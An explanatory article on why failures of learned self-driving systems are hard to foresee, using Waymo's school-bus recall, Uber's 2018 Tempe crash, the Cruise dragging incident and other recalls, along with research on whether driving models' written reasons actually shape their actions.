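# Foreseeing the failures of opaque AI systems: the case of self-driving cars

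## What makes a self-driving system opaque

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a vehicle within set conditions, with no human driver needed. Robotaxis are its best-known use. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Much of the software in such a car consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers can measure what a learned component does with any example, but they cannot fully explain why it does so, and so they have no dependable way to predict where it will go wrong. Whether other methods can predict these failures before someone gets hurt is an open question.

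### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a woman steps into the road from between two parked cars, thirty metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h. At that speed, it would reach her in under three seconds.

In the classical design, a chain of separate programs handles those seconds. Cameras pick up colour and the text on signs, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust that can obscure a camera's view. Perception software turns the sensor data into a short list of objects, including a pedestrian 29 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace. Localisation software works out where the car is. Prediction software then forecasts what everyone on the list will do over the next several seconds, including whether the pedestrian will keep crossing the lane or stop when she notices the car. Planning software chooses a path and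 speed based on the forecast, in this case braking hard, and control software converts the plan into commands for the brakes, throttle and steering.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes much the same chain and notes that any stage may mix signal processing, computer vision and machine learning. The learned stages therefore vary from maker to maker. Perception is usually learned, because neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set by training) outperformed image recognition methods built by hand over decades. Prediction is now commonly learned too, and planning increasingly is. Control still mostly relies on conventional engineering.

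Errors pass from one module to the next. If perception misses the woman, the car will still drive on, even if prediction and planning work flawlessly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main weaknesses of the modular design. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) points out that the root of a failure is also hard to find because each module may run hundreds or thousands of times during one test scenario, and every output affects what the sensors pick up next. Still, an engineer can check the log afterwards to see at which stage the woman disappeared from the data.

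### When one network does the driving

An end-to-end model is one network trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without separately designed stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in a system with separate stages, perception software may be tuned for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and reducing raw images to a list of objects discards information. For example, the list might leave out a glance over the shoulder that suggests a person is about to turn back. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design a few years ago. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the company had stuck with modules "because it was so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

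Guan and colleagues find that many systems called end-to-end keep intermediate structure, such as a map-like view of the scene from above. They differ from the old chain mainly in that training adjusts every part to improve the final plan. Waymo's cars are an example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a second interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a third predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. During training, corrections flow back through all three.

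The data passed between components has also changed. In early systems, a programmer decided what the entry for a vehicle should hold, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Now the components also exchange long strings of numbers whose format was learned in training, and nobody assigned a meaning to each number. Waymo also keeps a readable list of objects, which its engineers can at least compare with what was really on the street.

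Waymo also runs a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company argues that a pure end-to-end system is a black box, and its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that such systems do not meet its safety standard. He gave no figures, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) rightly adds that this standard benefits Waymo because of its head start. The validation layer does not eliminate opacity, since Waymo describes it as AI-based, and checking a path cannot protect a pedestrian whom nothing in the car has detected.

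### Models that write out their reasons

Vision-language-action models, a newer family of designs, seem to offer a way round the problem. They join a large model trained on images and text to a component that outputs driving actions, and many also output a written explanation with each manoeuvre. Some do everything in one model, while others use the slow language component for guidance and a faster planner to produce the path. NVIDIA's 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super takes in up to seven camera views and outputs a path with a written chain of causes. If a sentence like "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" actually produced the braking, engineers could read the cause of each decision in the text.

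Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the written reasons of four models affected their planned paths. They kept the camera images fixed, altered the reasons (reversing the stated decision, for instance) and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase and expressed the result as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking out the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, the result was 14 to 19 per cent. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text mattered more than what it said. Altering the reasons moved their paths by about 3 per cent on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved them by about 16 per cent.

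The same researchers checked whether the car went the way the text said it would. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, and in 66 of 74 on the dataset used to test the Alpamayo models. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, about what chance would produce. The measure is rough, since a nudge to the left on a road that bends right may well end on the right. AutoVLA is the more instructive case because its text and path nearly always agree, yet rewriting the text changes the path only a little. One would expect this if both follow from the same images and route instructions.

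Earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found that planning scores barely changed when they removed the written reasoning, but fell sharply when they removed data on the car's own motion and route. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene matter to the car. A green light does, for example, a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk would if they took one more step, and a van parked on the shoulder does not. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, four did worse than guessing, and a model's skill at the questions did not correlate with the accuracy of its paths. All of these are research models, not the software of a robotaxi fleet, and Alpamayo 2 Super is newer than the versions that Manalu and colleagues tested. Still, the survey *Beyond Textual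 Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that such text may explain an action after the fact without having determined it. Until someone shows that a given model's written reasons do determine its actions, they need to be tested like any other output.

### What opacity means

A system is opaque when its makers can observe its outputs but cannot fully explain why it produces them. This can be true even when nothing about the system is secret. The engineers who build a driving network can print out all of its code and weights, but they cannot point to the part that implements "stop for a child".

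In conventional safety-critical software, engineers can trace code to the requirements it serves, using a method described in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). They break a broad requirement down into narrower ones until each is precise enough to code directly, then mark every function with the number of the requirement it serves, often in a comment. Engineers can check these links in both directions. Code that serves no requirement may do something unwanted, and if no code serves a requirement, somebody probably forgot it. For a requirement about children in the road, the code might make the car brake if an object of the class "child" lies in its path and the car would reach it within four seconds. A reviewer can then question whether four seconds is enough on a wet road, or whether the rule should also cover a child standing just beside the path.

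A neural network still has to meet a broad requirement, but nothing connects that requirement to the network's weights. Engineers supply the training data, the network layout and the training settings, and the training run produces the weights. More diligence would not fix this, because, as Aravantinos and Diehl argue, engineers turn to networks exactly where they have failed to break a task such as "recognise a child" into steps precise enough to code. Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording the engineers' decisions and linking each version of a network to the score by which it beat the last. A safety conference rejected their paper, and one reviewer objected that tracing training data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection challenges the proposed remedy but not the explanation of the problem. It also bears on a formal problem for carmakers,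 which Borg, Englund and Durán (2017) observed in *Traceability and Deep Learning*. The carmakers' safety standard requires them to show that the finished product meets every safety requirement, even when a requirement can be traced only as far as a network.

Conventional software can also fail in ways that reviewers miss. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and blew up about forty seconds after launch, because a number in guidance code reused from Ariane 4 was too large for the space allotted to it. Engineers could review every line of the code, but they missed the fault. Afterwards, though, investigators could find the faulty instruction, explain how it had brought the rocket down and say what to change. Shaw and colleagues describe ordinary debugging as the same three tasks, locating, explaining and repairing, and judge that end-to-end driving systems give engineers little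 means of doing them. When a network misses a pedestrian, the team can add similar scenes to the training data and train again. They then have to test whether retraining has removed the fault or merely moved it, because they cannot tell from the new weights.

### Approved conditions and unfamiliar ones

The usual first defence is to restrict where the car may go. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. A robotaxi might be approved to drive on the mapped streets of one city, but not in snow.

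Inside those limits the car can still run into distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the example of a car that is trained in summer, when nobody wears a hat, and is thrown off by the first hat it encounters. Operational design domains don't mention hats. People write them in terms that matter to people, such as districts and speed limits, and the gaps in a training set may not match those categories. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest dividing a broad term like "urban" into narrower ones, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and checking that the training data covers each. They admit that engineers can hardly know in advance how fine the division has to be.

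The car can also cause the shift itself. A network trained on recordings of good human driving has few examples of a car that has drifted too close to the kerb. If the network makes a small error, the car ends up in a position that was rare in training, where a larger error is more likely. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors build up until the car leaves its route or hits something.

### Four things one may want to foresee

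The question "Could they have seen it coming?" can mean at least four things, and evidence that answers it in one sense may be useless in another. The examples below are invented.

| What one foresees | The question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | In what way can the system go wrong? | It detects a pedestrian at the kerb but forecasts that she will stay there. |
| Trigger | Under what conditions does that happen? | She is stepping backwards into the road while unloading a van. |
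| Rate | How often does it happen? | Once in five million miles of city driving. |
| Moment | Is it about to happen now? | Two seconds before the van, a warning comes up that the forecast is unreliable. |

The kind of failure, or failure mode, is what the car does wrong, and the trigger is what in the surroundings contributes to it. The two can overlap, because a sufficiently detailed description of a failure mode includes its trigger. The distinction is still useful because, with learned components, triggers are much harder to foresee than failure modes. Anyone could list "fails to yield to a pedestrian" as a possible failure, but hardly anyone would have foreseen that a hat could trigger it. The rate of failure can be known even when the other three are unknown. For example, a fleet's crash count per million miles does not reveal what the next crash will look like.

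Each kind of foresight also allows a different response. A company that knows what triggers a failure can retrain the system or remove the condition from the operational design domain. Knowing the failure rate helps it decide whether to put the car on the road at all. Warning of the moment of failure helps only if it leaves time to slow down, stop or call for remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the driverless vehicle.

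In the United States, two federal agencies deal with failures that nobody foresaw, or that somebody foresaw but did not prevent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces vehicle safety standards. Companies also notify it of recalls. For an ADS, these are often software recalls, in which the company files a formal defect notice and remedies the defect by changing software or operating limits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and other incidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which it can't order anyone to follow, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Both agencies have been looking into Waymo cars that drove past school buses stopped for children in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025, and Waymo notified it of a software recall that December. NTSB's *Automated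 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from March, does not yet give a probable cause.

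## The robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

A US school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign. Driving past it is a serious traffic violation in all 50 states, because a child may be about to cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on while the arm was still out.

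### The cause Waymo found

Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its driving software already had features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi might be standing where a city bus needs to pull out. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classed a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. Waymo did not explain what the new method predicted in these cases. Perhaps it predicted that the bus was about to pull away, which would make a car waiting near it look like an obstacle.

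Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Staff monitoring the fleet noticed the event but only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault. In October, Waymo engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. It reached the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The updated software is supposed to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way.

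The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. By the time it filed the notice, every affected car had the new software, and since Waymo owns them all, it had no other owners to notify. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last update. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

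NHTSA learned of the problem from television. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The agency opened an evaluation on 17 October and described the event in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its left side. NHTSA had only this one incident, but it judged that earlier ones were likely, given the fleet's mileage and what Waymo had told it. The Atlanta event also took place on 22 September and may be the first one that Waymo lists, though neither filing connects them.

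### Austin's cameras and Waymo's refusal

The Austin Independent School District could count violations because it had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer wrote back on 20 November that five more violations had happened since. By then the district had documented 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. In one, the Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

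Those five violations are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they seem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) presents them as having come after the update, but the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. An incident on 1 December, after the rollout had finished, is stronger evidence. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, says a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

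The district's letter also demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) asking whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall but kept operating. Sneed told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

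Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the cars by saying that the November updates had made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In January he repeated the claim and added that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, as Education Week (2026) reports. He may well be right. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and Waymo accounts for very few of them, but it also has very few of the cars. A fair comparison requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter, and Peña's statements included no violation rate for either. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped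 school bus.

Even if Waymo's rate were favourable, part of the district's complaint would still hold. The district can fine a human driver who passes a bus, and its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, credits the cameras with a fall in repeat offences. A fault in Waymo's software, however, is present in every car running that software until engineers find it. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the company kept exposing children to an avoidable danger after at least two attempted fixes had failed.

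In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. He said "another two or three violations" followed, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a different cause from the one in the recall notice. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A westbound school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

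Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody was hit.

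The hotfix could not have prevented this, because it was meant to keep a car waiting beside a school bus, and this car was already waiting when a person released it. The software had flagged its uncertainty in time, which is the kind of warning engineers want before a failure, but the human check that followed failed. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered as they did or how well they could see the bus.

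A wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, which is far worse than a wrong "yes", which would have kept an empty car standing for another minute or so. A designer could guard against a wrong "no" by requiring a second person to confirm it, or by holding the car in place for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. The NTSB doesn't describe any such check.

NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might be a weak point. On 3 December it asked Waymo what criteria determine when a remote agent may let a car pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo designs the screens that agents use. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the Oltorf Street event. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote assistance across the industry, according to School Bus Fleet.

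The NTSB is also investigating an event that happened two days later on a special-needs route in Austin. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The recall query and the conflicting counts

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether a remedy worked, and it can then demand a new or wider recall. It opened this one because "a majority of incidents" came after Waymo had finished installing the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency has not found that the fix failed, and is now investigating what caused the later incidents.

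How many incidents there were depends on who was counting and what they counted.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the fault in the recall | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Atlanta Public Schools | Waymo cars passing buses with the stop arm out | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars | Start of the school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
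| Austin school district | The same | Start of the school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| NHTSA's recall query | Citations from the Austin district | Not given | 8 |

The Atlanta figure comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's figure is low partly because it leaves out events that brought no citation, such as the one on 22 September, and those that Waymo attributed to other causes. NHTSA's questions to Waymo were much broader, covering any alleged case of a car passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing. The figure of eight comes from *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the small blog Bot Mutiny. The blogger read the query and could not reconcile the number with the district's 19. NHTSA keeps confidential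 both its own total and the number of incidents Waymo reported.

The phrase "a majority" therefore leaves unclear which incidents NHTSA counted. Austin and Atlanta had together recorded 25 incidents by 20 November 2025. Nearly all of them must have happened before the fix was complete, unless several fell in the last three days. If NHTSA counted all 25, a majority after the fix would mean roughly 25 more since then, far more than the public record contains. Either the agency knows of many later incidents that nobody has made public, or its count omits many of the early ones.

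A majority of incidents after the fix also doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the last car was updated, and almost a year passed between that update and the query. Incidents could have become less frequent and still been more numerous over the longer period. But they did continue, although the recall was supposed to end them.

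Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, that is real progress, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations are also an incomplete measure, as the event of 22 September showed. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* adds that the company supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that can change over time.

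### What Waymo could have foreseen

This kind of failure was easy to foresee. Anyone listing the things a robotaxi must not do would put passing a stopped school bus near the top, and the rule against it is old and clear.

Part of the trigger was foreseeable too. Waymo's software treated a school bus as both a vehicle to wait for and a vehicle to keep clear of. Without looking inside any network, an engineer could have compared those two instructions and asked which should take priority when they conflict. Waymo settled that question with the hotfix, and could have done so before August.

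It was harder to foresee that the August release would trigger the conflict. According to Waymo, earlier software had included the features for keeping clear of buses without producing this behaviour. Engineers testing the new prediction method alone might have found that its forecasts had improved, and a review of the yielding features would have shown no changes. The fault arose only when the two worked together, so running the complete release on recordings of stopped school buses might have exposed it. Waymo did not state in the recall notice what tests it had run before the release, and NHTSA has asked for this information.

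Waymo referred only to changes in the "method for predicting" and did not say whether that method was a neural network. It was probably at least partly learned, given how Waymo describes its system elsewhere. If so, the engineers could not have discovered the new behaviour by reading the weights. But two pieces of hand-written code can also clash in this way, and the recall notice does not show which kind of failure this was.

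Waymo's engineers reached a clear and plausible explanation within weeks, but they did so by working backwards from events on the road. In October they knew which outcome to explain and had recordings of it. To foresee the problem in August, they would have had to pick out this one interaction, which may seem obvious in hindsight, from all the ways a new prediction method might affect the rest of the software.

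The explanation also doesn't account for all the violations, which continued after the last car had the hotfix. Atlanta's count goes back to May, which suggests that at least one case came before the August release. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, whereas the recall notice concerns cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. In a later statement quoted by Koopman, Waymo said it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on various light patterns, and the question sent to Michigan in January was about whether a bus's signals were active. Both suggest that the software also had trouble recognising the signals, which would be a second trigger for the same failure. Waymo has not confirmed this, and NHTSA's query now includes finding the causes of the later incidents.

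Unlike any software fix, the district's demand that Waymo keep its cars off the road while school buses were running would have worked whatever the cause of the failures. It amounted to narrowing the operational design domain by time of day, which requires knowing only the kind of failure and the bus timetable. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day. Some passengers might also have been less safe, because they would have travelled with human drivers instead. Waymo claims 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support its claim to be safer.

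## What other crashes and recalls show about unforeseen failures

Waymo told NHTSA that it had traced its school bus failures to a particular software release. Companies seldom explain that much. For most other failures of automated driving, the public relies on crash investigations, brief recall notices and news reports. The oldest of these accounts is the most detailed, because federal investigators went through the car's data almost second by second.

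### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with an ADS that Uber was developing hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the system made a mistake.

The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds earlier, ample time to stop from 45 mph. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her and what path it predicted for her.

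| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stays where it is, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's way |
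| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last 1.2 seconds it did not predict that she would end up directly in front of the car. Two design rules explain most of this. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the record of where that object had been, so each change discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also assumed a typical goal for each class, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow the lane and an unknown object to stay still.

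Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have saved her, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have projected her movement forward if it had kept recognising her as a pedestrian.

Another rule delayed the braking because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When only very hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently instead of braking hard to lessen the impact. Uber had also arranged for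 Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo's brake module had no way to rank competing commands.

In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. If she had been watching the road instead of her phone, she would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed. Uber knew that its software would misjudge some situations, and it relied on one operator to catch them all. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor and found that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations.

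Uber later changed all of these rules. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, braked without the one-second delay and braked hard even when it could only lessen an impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the software recognised the woman at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a single crash that it already knew the software had to handle.

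The fleet's earlier record had given little warning. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and none involved an Uber car hitting a person.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a redacted review of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

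The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. She stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of a junction and crossed the car's lane. While she was in it, the car accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph because its prediction model, which Exponent describes as based on deep learning, forecast that she would clear its lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic then blocked her and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

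The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software then tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and the car sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed. Exponent calculated that the car could only just have avoided her if it had braked the moment she landed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) concludes from this that stopping in time was physically possible. That is true, but it leaves the software no time to recognise what had landed in front of it. Koopman argues more convincingly that the events in the next lane were a warning, and that the car did not slow down for them. Exponent doubts that a reasonable human driver would have avoided her.

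Exponent is much more critical of what followed, noting that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. The Cruise car drove on because its collision software relied on a track of the woman that no longer matched her real position, and so registered a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software rejected the spot because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off. The woman's legs were in view of the left camera the whole time. The car stopped again only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

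Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault. Every part had apparently done what its designers intended. Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design itself could not handle the situation. He cites Cruise staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence may well deserve that description, but people do end up under cars. A rule that the car must stay where it is after hitting someone, until a human has checked, would have covered this case even if nobody had foreseen the Nissan's role in it.

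The recall covered 950 units. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described an update to the collision software that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise had also spent three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem might recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise could make this rough estimate once it knew what kind of failure to look for. A small fleet might drive for years without encountering a fault this rare, but a fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would encounter it every 5 to 50 weeks.

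### A towed pickup and a wooden pole

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it straddled a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it the same day. Waymo (2024) points out that the towing was improper, but human drivers have to cope with badly towed vehicles too. The second collision is more worrying than the first because every car running the same software shares its faults.

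The cars had detected the pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists the safety risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. In its public account of the recall, Waymo attributed the error to the persistent mismatch between the directions the pickup and the tow truck were facing. The software may have expected the pickup to move in the direction it was facing. According to NHTSA (2024), Waymo had updated all 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the notice.

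Cruise had already fixed a related problem in March 2023, nine months before Waymo's collisions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes Cruise software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which consist of joined sections. A Waymo engineer who read that report might have thought to test other vehicles that move as a joined pair, though perhaps not a pickup travelling backwards at an angle.

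The next recall followed a minor crash on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The poles stood level with the road surface, with no kerb, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road and in the car's intended path, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. The damage score is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without some such estimate, a car would brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

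Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard edges to the map. Koopman, in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), objects that the map was never wrong, because cars can drive on the full width of that alley. He calls the map change a workaround. It helps cars avoid only the poles that Waymo has mapped, so avoiding an unmapped pole depends on the software change alone.

The remedy reached all 672 vehicles, the entire fleet, within about two weeks, but it may not have covered enough kinds of obstacle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that the company replaced in November 2024, five months after the pole fix. Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists chains and gates alongside poles as obstacles that Waymo's cars had hit at low speed. Chains and gates, like poles, are solid and easy to underrate, but the fix for poles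 probably did not carry over to them.

### Dark traffic lights and deep water

When a power failure hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Lung and Carlson, in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, put this down to confusion over the unlit traffic lights. They do not explain whether the software failed to recognise the unlit lights or recognised them but had no workable rule for how to respond.

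Engineers usually want a car to stop when its software can't resolve a situation. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a power cut darkens many junctions at once, so every car in the area meets the same trigger within minutes. An engineer who tested one car at one dark signal might have judged a long, cautious halt acceptable without seeing the traffic jam that many such halts cause together. The Cruise crash involved a similar flaw, since pulling over was also meant to reduce danger.

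Four months later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to get through, slowed down, and drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow for such water but not stop.

Here the car detected the water but responded wrongly, and Waymo has not explained why. Perhaps nobody had written a requirement to stop for water of unknown depth. Or the software may have balanced the risk of entering the water against the risk of stopping on a fast road, where the driver behind might not react in time. Cruise recalled cars over that second risk, because they braked unexpectedly and could be hit from behind (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, 2024).

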